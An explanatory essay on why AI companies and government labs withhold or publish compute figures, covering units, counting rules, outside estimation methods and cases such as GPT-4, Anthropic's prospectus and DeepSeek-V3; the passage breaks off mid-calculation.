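# Secrecy and openness in reporting AI compute: companies, government laboratories and who may see the figures

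## What a compute account contains and what its figures reveal

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, and is among the biggest costs of building a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so competitors, investors, regulators and foreign governments want to know how much a developer has and how the developer uses it. AI companies and government laboratories keep records of this but publish only fragments. They argue that publishing fuller figures would help competitors or rival states, or endanger their facilities. Critics reply that nobody can oversee a technology whose main input is hidden. Whether publishing a figure does harm depends a good deal on what outsiders could work out from it, which depends on its units and what it leaves out.

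### Units

The smallest unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers give the size of a training run in total FLOP. The Perceptron, a neural network of the 1950s, took about 700,000 FLOP to train, according to *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in a computing journal. A leading model today takes more than 10²⁵, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

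A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. *DRTriton* (2026) describes training a model to write code for AI chips. The main training ran on eight Nvidia H100 chips for about ten days, or 1,920 GPU-hours. The FLOP total is the chip time multiplied by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches in practice. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the usual number format, so one H100 GPU-hour yields between 1.1 and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A reader who knows the GPU-hours and the chip, but not the utilisation, is therefore still uncertain of the FLOP total by a factor of about 1.7.

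An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, not of work done. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### The three parts of the account

A compute account is an organisation's record of the compute it has, what it was used for and how much each use took. The compute inventory lists how many chips of each kind the organisation owns or rents. The chips an organisation owns can differ from those it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google owns a huge fleet and gives only some of it to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The account also gives the training compute of each model, in FLOP. The compute allocation is the share of capacity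 that goes to each use, such as serving customers, running research experiments or training the next release.

The uses listed in a compute account should add up to the compute that was available, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they could run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how rival states could check each other's promises, uses this to test for secret training runs. If declared uses cover nearly all the chip-hours in a set of data centres, there is no room left for a large secret run there.

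Most big developers could produce such an account fairly easily. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes compute's share of research spending as a measure of how far AI has taken over AI research. It rates this figure as highly feasible to collect, because organisations already track the spending for budgets and tax. Cloud companies also give customers tools to track their usage. Comparing two accounts is harder, because their figures may not mean the same thing.

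### Counting rules

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have called for a common standard for compute accounting, modeled on financial accounting. American firms follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, so a lender can compare one firm's accounts with another's, and a firm with several banks can add up its balances. Compute has no equivalent standard, and in some large companies even the divisions keep inconsistent records. CSET wants standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to bring together companies that already track their compute and write one. It expects companies to use the standard for budgets and due diligence, and others to use it to measure environmental effects, see who has access to compute, and decide which models are large enough to need extra safeguards.

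Accounting principles are a good comparison for a compute standard. They cover how a firm counts, while a separate body of securities law requires listed firms to disclose the results. A private firm can keep immaculate books that no outsider reads. A compute standard could likewise set rules for counting compute without making the figures any less secret.

Research papers already contain small compute accounts, which show how much a total depends on what it includes. People publishing a paper usually have less to hide than a company does. *It's All Training* (2026), on language models trained entirely on machine-written text, lists every cluster job connected with that text, for a total of 16,044 GPU-hours. Producing the final version took 6,144.6 of them, and exploratory development took the other 62 percent. These figures exclude calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran on Google's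 chips. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a total of about 61,000 GPU-hours. It classes only about 1,000 of the original study's 48,000 GPU-hours, or 2 percent, as failed runs, calibration and pilots, and its total excludes a further 3,500 spent generating tasks. Part of the gap between 62 and 2 percent is probably due to labelling, since a paper about how results change with scale counts most of its experiments as results rather than pilots.

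Two bodies have written rules for measuring the training compute of larger models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set out its rules in a May 2024 brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. The European Commission (2025) wrote its rules because some duties under EU law depend on training compute, and put them in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

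The Forum and the Commission both count every operation as one, whatever the numerical precision, and both let developers calculate the total from either the model's design or chip time. Both leave out abandoned work: the Forum excludes discarded versions and branches, and the Commission excludes research that helped only through the lessons people drew from it. They also exclude recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory. This makes sense if the total is meant to stand for a model's capability, since the repeats add nothing to what the model learns, but it makes the total harder to check against the work the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the case of a run honestly declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, so that a third of the work is missing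 from the declaration.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, unless the data is publicly accessible. It includes samples the developer discarded, so if a model wrote 100 samples and the developer kept 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Frontier Model Forum has no rule on synthetic data. The Forum accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5 percent, whereas the Commission accepts an overall error of 30 percent, partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends.

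The table shows how these choices affect the figures for a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). Values are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the compute did | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the released model | 6 | counts | counts |
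| Generated private synthetic text | 2 | no rule | counts |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | 2 | excludes | excludes |
| Trained a version later abandoned | 3 | excludes | excludes |
| Ran exploratory experiments | 17 | excludes | excludes |
| **Total** | **30** | **6 or 8** | **8** |

The developer could truthfully publish 6, 8 or 30. The example is not extreme. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3 and 22.6 percent.

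Some compute that shapes a model falls outside the official count. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with policy staff at Google DeepMind, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. The Commission also leaves out the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The rules are less clear about the compute used to run a reward model, and developers might read them differently. The developers in *Thomson* (2026), who followed the Commission's chip-time method, kept 32 chips busy scoring answers throughout each reinforcement-learning stage and counted them as a separate block.

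### What a rival could work out

The inventory limits what its owner can do. If a rival learns that a developer has 100,000 H100s, it can calculate that a 100-day run at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a much larger run would have to wait for more chips. It can also use the growth of the stock to guess when the next big model will come. The kinds of chip show which suppliers the developer depends on.

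A fair amount of this is already known, or nearly so. Public reporting alone is patchy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. But analysts can also use chip makers' revenue, financial filings and the electricity that data centres draw. From such evidence, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI had helped by publishing its electrical capacity, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, mainly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its fleet. A published total would refine a competitor's estimate of OpenAI's capacity by perhaps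 a quarter, which is hard to call a serious loss of commercial secrecy. A list of buildings, with the chips in each and their power supply, would be more dangerous to publish because a saboteur could use it.

Training compute is more revealing, because of a rule of thumb that connects it to the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Learning from the token takes a second pass, backwards through the model, with about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token. People often write this rule as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, and N counts only these "active" parameters.

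Suppose a developer reports using 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a rival can divide the total by 6 × 10¹² and estimate that the developer used about 100 trillion tokens. That is 100 tokens for every active parameter, which shows how the developer balanced data against model size. The rival can also estimate the cost. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the run would take about 420 million GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, that is between $630 million and $1.3 billion.

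The inference is weaker than it looks. A rival that doesn't know the number of active parameters has only the product of that number and the tokens processed, though the finished model's speed and price give some hints. The count of tokens processed also includes repeated text. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer runs 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, so the rule gives 10 trillion tokens.

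Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores, also complicates the calculation. The model has to write its answers before it can learn from them, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimates that writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, on top of the six for training. If half of the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to this practice, with the model writing each token once and training on it once, the ordinary training text would come to 50 trillion tokens, half what the rival had inferred. The practice would add another 37.5 trillion.

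What I would expect a competitor to value most, if the report allowed an "I", is efficiency.

Analysts at Epoch AI estimate unknown training totals from benchmark scores by fitting curves to models whose compute is known. A competitor can compare such an estimate with the total a developer reports. If a model scores like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP but its developer reports 2 × 10²⁶, the developer has found a way to reach that score with a fifth of the compute, and everyone else learns that this is possible. Without the published figure, outside estimates can be very imprecise. Epoch AI gives its most speculative ones a margin of about 31 times in either direction. A disclosure accurate to 30 percent removes far more uncertainty than a published chip count would.

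Whether the allocation is harmless or sensitive depends on how finely the developer divides it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users. A competitor could use that split to guess roughly what it costs OpenAI to serve its customers, but could do little else with it. A competitor that saw the shares for individual projects could tell which ideas the developer is backing and which it has dropped. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

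A company that copies others should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its research compute. The figures give this only weak support. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai barely does, and data from three companies with wide error margins cannot settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that knowledge leaking from the leading companies has not spared their followers the need to run experiments.

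Readers can also combine figures that look harmless separately to estimate one that a developer may have meant to keep secret. Suppose a developer publishes a capacity of one million H100-equivalents and later says that a tenth of its compute goes to final training runs. Assuming 40 percent utilisation, anybody can estimate its yearly budget for final training runs at about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate is rough, partly because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

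### Reasons for secrecy

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for caution about disclosing compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, although they want governments to know more about it. They observe that frontier developers increasingly withhold the training compute of their flagship models. Some companies let only a small group of employees see such details. They argue that publishing the figures could show competitors and rival states how much they would need to invest to match an existing model. Several of them worked at OpenAI, so they knew the practice at first hand and their employer had an interest in it. Their argument rests on incentives, and they give no example of a leaked compute figure that did this kind of damage.

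Commercial competitors would mainly want the figures for training compute and the finer details of its allocation. Rival states would want these and the inventory, because the combined stock of a country's developers indicates what that country could build. The most detailed inventory information is also sensitive for physical and cyber security. Cloud companies say little about the location, capacity and operation of their large data centres, and Sastry and colleagues warn that demands for access could open new routes of attack.

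The legal risk of disclosure comes mostly from figures on training compute. Some laws impose duties on developers of models above a threshold in FLOP, so a published total can show whether those duties apply. Copyright holders might also be interested in a token count derived from that total. The risk to reputation comes more from figures on how compute is allocated. A company that has promised to take safety seriously may not want to publish the share its safety researchers get, and a large energy bill or an expensive failed run makes poor publicity. Others have no reason to accept secrecy that only spares a developer embarrassment.

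The people who run a government laboratory's computers may not be the ones who decide what to disclose about them. If a computer is used for weapons or intelligence work, its inventory, allocation and individual runs can be classified, and staff who disclose them may be breaking the law. Sastry and colleagues single out military data centres as especially sensitive.

Giving the figures to a regulator in confidence reduces these risks but does not remove them. A regulator that collected every developer's figures would have data on the whole frontier, and Sastry and colleagues expect commercial and foreign spies to target that data. An official who left for a competing company could also remember something valuable to it.

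### Reasons for openness

The same paper sets out much of the opposing case. Training compute is a rough sign of what a general-purpose model can do, and developers know it approximately before training starts, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine. Forecasters also need a record of compute and results to estimate which abilities might appear next and who will be able to build them.

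Energy use is a weaker reason to publish FLOP figures, because electricity figures would be more useful, but outsiders often have neither. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which tried to estimate the training emissions of thousands of models, found few standard methods for carbon accounting in AI and almost no disclosure.

Researchers want the figures so they can repeat experiments and judge whether a result came from a better method or from more compute. *Please Report Your Compute* found that none of the prize-winning papers at three leading AI conferences in 2021 had stated their compute unambiguously. Most of the prize-winners had no trade secrets to protect, and habit and a lack of tools explain some of the omissions.

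Secrecy between states can lead them to overestimate each other's capabilities. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more. A government that can see a rival's data centres but not what they are doing may likewise assume the worst. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that openness could sometimes speed up a race instead. This might happen, for example, if the true figure turns out to be higher than the rival's guess.

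## OpenAI's silence on GPT-4 and what outsiders could estimate

OpenAI used to publish the training compute of its models. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues, lists each model's total in an appendix. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens. The paper also names the chips, Nvidia V100s in a cluster that Microsoft supplied. Anyone can check the total with the 6ND rule, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens and gives 3.15 × 10²³.

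OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's exam results in detail but leaves out its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI had published such details for GPT-3 in 2020. It explains the omission in half a sentence, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

OpenAI did publish compute in relative terms. It wanted to predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute, so it fitted a curve to their results:

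L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, L is the loss (how badly the model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code), and a, b and c are constants. The published plot sets GPT-4's compute at 1. Changing the unit of compute alters only a, so a reader can still take b and c from the plot and estimate the loss at ten times GPT-4's compute. Without the unit, however, a reader can't tell from the plot how much the training cost or how efficient it was. A second plot shows results on HumanEval, a public set of programming problems. If OpenAI had given the compute in FLOP, a rival could have run its own models on the same problems and compared how well each company's models performed for the compute used.

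### Competition

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge in the week of GPT-4's release that competition was then a more pressing reason for the company's silence than safety, though he expected safety to become more important.

OpenAI gave one set of reasons for all the details it withheld about GPT-4, and they fit some details better than others. Competitors could have copied design choices from a description of the architecture, but they would mainly have used the compute total to judge how much to spend. Epoch AI estimates that total at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times GPT-3's, which would help a company decide whether to order 10,000 chips or 30,000.

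That secret lasted about four months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to details leaked in July 2023, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. In November the start-up Inflection announced a model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in December Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10²⁵. The leak is unlikely to have prompted either model, because companies order chips and plan runs many months ahead, and Google had probably settled on the size of Gemini before July. More likely, the well-funded rivals had already worked out roughly what they needed to spend.

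Inflection later said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, so it evidently had a figure for GPT-4 that it was willing to rely on. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as its predecessor, as Epoch AI assumes, the 40 percent implies at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. That minimum is within about a fifth of Epoch AI's own estimate, but Inflection may have taken its figure from the same leak, which would weaken the confirmation.

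The plots that OpenAI did publish may have encouraged competitors more than the total compute would have. They showed that performance improved so regularly with compute that a company could forecast the result of a huge training run from tiny ones, which would reassure a company about to spend a hundred million dollars on a run.

GPT-4's compute total would be much less valuable to a rival now than in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is about 45 times as large. Yet OpenAI still has not disclosed GPT-4's total, and Epoch AI estimates it from second-hand reports. Commercial value can hardly explain OpenAI's continued silence, unless the company fears that releasing one old figure would bring demands for the new ones.

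### Safety

The technical report does not explain how a FLOP total could be dangerous. The closest it comes is OpenAI's concern, in a long appendix on risks called the system card, that the launch of GPT-4 could set off a race in which companies lower their safety standards. A published total might add to such a race by showing competitors how much compute they would need. But this harm depends on the same few competitors as the commercial one, because nobody without thousands of advanced chips can act on the number. A criminal who wants to misuse a model needs access to the model. Safety is a better reason for withholding training methods, which could help a less wealthy group build something dangerous.

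There are also safety reasons to publish compute figures. In the same document, OpenAI says that predicting capabilities before training is important for safety, and hopes that developers will routinely register such predictions before large runs. To check such a prediction against the curve it was based on, an outsider would need to know how much compute the run used.

OpenAI accepted that secrecy meant losing some of the scientific value of openness. It committed to independent auditing and planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against that value. In the passage, OpenAI did not name these parties or set a date. Under the plan, it would also choose the people who judged its reasons for secrecy.

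### How the practice spread

Google published the training compute for PaLM in 2022 but not for PaLM 2 in May 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated its estimates as high-precision for nine of them, which came from Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Inflection and three Chinese companies. None of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI had no estimate for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but listed them because of how well they performed and how many chips their developers had.

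The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that began at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. Separate indicators cover compute for the final training run, total compute including research, and hardware. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some companies were more open, such as DeepSeek, which has published its count of training hours.

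Compute figures are scarcest for the newest models. Epoch AI's database includes 1,102 "notable" models, and about half have no compute figure of any kind, according to Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford. Our World in Data published an appeal to the companies in December 2026. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that none of the leading models on the appeal's timeline has a compute total from its developer, and almost none from the year before the appeal has even a crude estimate.

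Bachler (2026) wrote the appeal, *AI leaders say they want transparency*, with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina. They want the figures to find out what is driving progress in AI. If most of it comes from more compute, shortages of chips, electricity and factories could slow it down. If most of it comes from better methods, which the article calls know-how, progress could continue or speed up without those limits, and governments would have less time to react. They add that companies already have the numbers and could publish them at once.

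The practical point is right, but training totals alone would not settle the question because they leave out experiments. Experiments supply much of the know-how and, by Denain and Wu's estimates, use more research compute than final runs do. A company could keep its final runs the same size, triple its experiments and appear to be advancing on know-how alone. Training totals would still be a large improvement on the present record, which does not let outsiders make even a first estimate of how much progress comes from compute and how much from know-how.

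### Three ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and its training data. For language models, its analysts usually use the 6ND rule. For unusual or older designs, they add up the operations layer by layer, as they did for the model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They calculate that processing one token took about 3.1 × 10⁸ operations, and multiply by three to include learning from it. The paper gives batches of 25,000 tokens and 300,000 training steps, or 7.5 billion tokens, so training took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This method needs very little guesswork, but it doesn't work when a developer discloses neither parameters nor tokens.

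The next option is to multiply chip time by the chips' peak speed and utilisation.

OpenAI said that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days. From this, Epoch AI estimates 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 30 percent utilisation and 16-bit numbers, a format in which a V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second. Both assumptions can be wrong, but the error from utilisation is usually small, and the number format matters more. For MedBERT, a medical model whose developers reported one V100 running for a week, not knowing the format makes the total uncertain by a factor of four.

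The same calculation gives between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, using the leaked figures and an A100's peak of 312 trillion operations a second. The range is narrow because it assumes the leak is correct. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, and most of the 31-fold margin reflects doubt about the leak.

When neither method works, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute is known and uses the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Because training methods improve over time, it compares the model only with others at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

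To test this method, the analysts removed known models one at a time and estimated each one's training compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high, probably because the model was unusually efficient and so scored like a bigger one.

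The average error of 2.2 was measured only on models whose developers had published enough to establish the true value, and the leading closed models may be further from the curve. To turn a score into compute, the method also has to assume a certain efficiency, which is what Our World in Data wants to measure. The result therefore cannot show whether the score came from efficiency or from compute. Epoch AI tells users to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores. It also declines to use the method on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as most leading models now do.

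Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades. The last column of the table converts each margain into time, using a growth rate of about 4.3-fold a year, which is Our World in Data's figure for the training compute of notable models since 2010.

| Grade | 90 percent interval | Typical basis | Growth that the margin equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Developer's own figures, or one small assumption such as utilisation | 9 months |
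| Likely | 10 times either way | An important detail missing, such as number format | 19 months |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Plausible ranges for chips and training time | 28 months |

A speculative estimate is therefore too imprecise to distinguish a typical model of one year from a typical model of two years later. But each grade describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and data), so a model can get a low grade because of its parameter count even when its compute is better known. Our World in Data's warning that estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more is accurate for the worst cases but too pessimistic for some others.

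GPT-6 Astra is probably one of the others. Its estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the highest in the database. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, so outsiders cannot calculate its training compute from parameters and tokens. But they know roughly how many chips it used. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted a similar number. OpenAI had withheld details of GPT-4's hardware in 2023 for reasons of competition and safety, but by 2026 its president was mentioning the chip count in an interview, presumably because it was impressive.

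The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, each capable of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 109 days, a plausible length for a training run. If the run lasted between 60 and 150 days, at a utilisation between 30 and 50 percent, the total was between 3.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training in 8-bit numbers could double it. The claim about the chips removed most of the uncertainty, since a margin of 31 in each direction would allow a run of three and a half days or one of nine years, and neither is plausible.

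### Power, chip sales and a share prospectus

Outsiders can also estimate how many chips a developer has, most directly from its electrical power. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were newer and did more computation per watt.

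If a developer does not publish how much power its data centre can use, analysts can estimate it from satellite images. Cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, and analysts can estimate from its size and number how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power it can use. The images do not show who is using the chips, so they would not have revealed that xAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

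Sales figures put an upper limit on the number of AI chips that all companies combined can be running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long buyers took to install them. Sales figures can also show sudden changes in supply. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But outsiders cannot tell from a shipment total how Google divides the chips between its own use and its customers.

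Company filings give more direct evidence about individual developers. In October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange. American law requires a company selling shares this way to publish a prospectus with the facts that matter to investors, which for an AI company include the cost of compute. Anthropic's prospectus reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). An amended version added the third quarter, when Anthropic spent more than in the whole first half. Sacra, which compiles data on companies for investors, puts the third-quarter figure at $9.863 billion. Josh You compares this with $433 million for all of 2023 in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x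 per year*.

At Denain and Wu's $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the $9.863 billion bill would rent between 1.5 and 3.0 million H100s around the clock for the quarter's 2,208 hours. The lower chip count is more likely because the expense includes infrastructure besides chips, GPU prices had risen by about 30 percent earlier in the year, and about half the money went on compute bought at short notice. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic reported spending $5.0 billion on such compute and said it "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts.

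The prospectus also puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. Google's cloud business accounts for about $121.3 billion of the total, up from $114.5 billion in the version filed a week earlier.

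Some of this is plainly useful to competitors, who can see that Anthropic ran short of compute, paid heavily to fill the gap, and depends on Google, which competes with it. It is hard to argue that these facts are safe to publish while the FLOP total of a three-year-old model is not. Anthropic had a good reason to disclose them. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it was offering about 801 million shares of its own at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before expenses.

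The sums are in dollars, and readers cannot work out the training compute of a particular Claude model from them. The prospectus cannot have contained that figure, because Our World in Data, in its appeal six weeks after the first public filing, still found no total from a developer for any leading model. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost roughly $1 billion to $2 billion at the same hourly prices, or 10 to 20 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter. The filing shows that Anthropic could have paid for such a run, but not whether it did. The quarterly expense also combines research with serving customers, although the shares of compute that Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* help to divide it.

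Investor documents can give more detail. Epoch AI could separate research compute, other compute and staff costs for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Even exact dollar figures can be hard to compare between companies, because companies account for cloud sales differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, counted a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Counting the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models could raise the figure for OpenAI's capacity by about a quarter, and by half at most.

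### Whether the remaining error matters

One reading is that secrecy protects very little. A competitor deciding how much to spend needs an estimate accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and can now usually get one. For example, an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70 percent of OpenAI's own. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill for the year at just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, so the memo may have been wrong, or Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Either way, OpenAI had a usable estimate to compare with its own figure.

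The opposing reading is that the error remaining in outside estimates hides the most valuable information. The range for GPT-6 Astra, from 3.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, spans a factor of about four, which is a year of growth at the usual rate. A rival would like to know whether OpenAI made a large gain in efficiency, as the low end would imply, or mostly bought a bigger run, as the high end would. OpenAI therefore still has something to protect with a new model, and the argument that everyone already knows the figure is hasty.

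But the size of the error depends on who is making the estimate. A competing developer can fit performance curves to its own recent models, whose compute it knows exactly, while Epoch AI has to rely on older models with published details. The competitor also hires engineers from the companies whose compute it is trying to estimate, and Google, as a competitor, rents chips to them. The competitor's remaining error is probably much smaller than the public's. A newspaper reader or a member of parliament probably has a larger error, because they have no such sources and depend on whatever the companies choose to mention.

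That dependence mattered in 2025, when people were arguing about whether larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Each main GPT release had taken roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer calculates that on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded from indirect evidence that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. It also thought that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI knew both totals and could have settled that part of the argument by publishing them.

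Uncertainty this large can also leave people who rely on public information unable to tell whether a developer has extra legal duties. European rules impose these duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which are presumed to pose systemic risk. Epoch AI found 33 models above that threshold and another 22 that it believed were below it but could not confidently rule out.

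## DeepSeek's published count of training hours

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, published the chip time used to train its new model, DeepSeek-V3, a kind of figure that OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips into three stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, took 2.664 million hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour and got $5.576 million.

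In the next sentence, DeepSeek warned that the count covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the size of the cluster, 2,048 H800s, and it released the model for anyone to download. It did not disclose how much compute its experiments had used or how many chips it owned.

### Checking the hours

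DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

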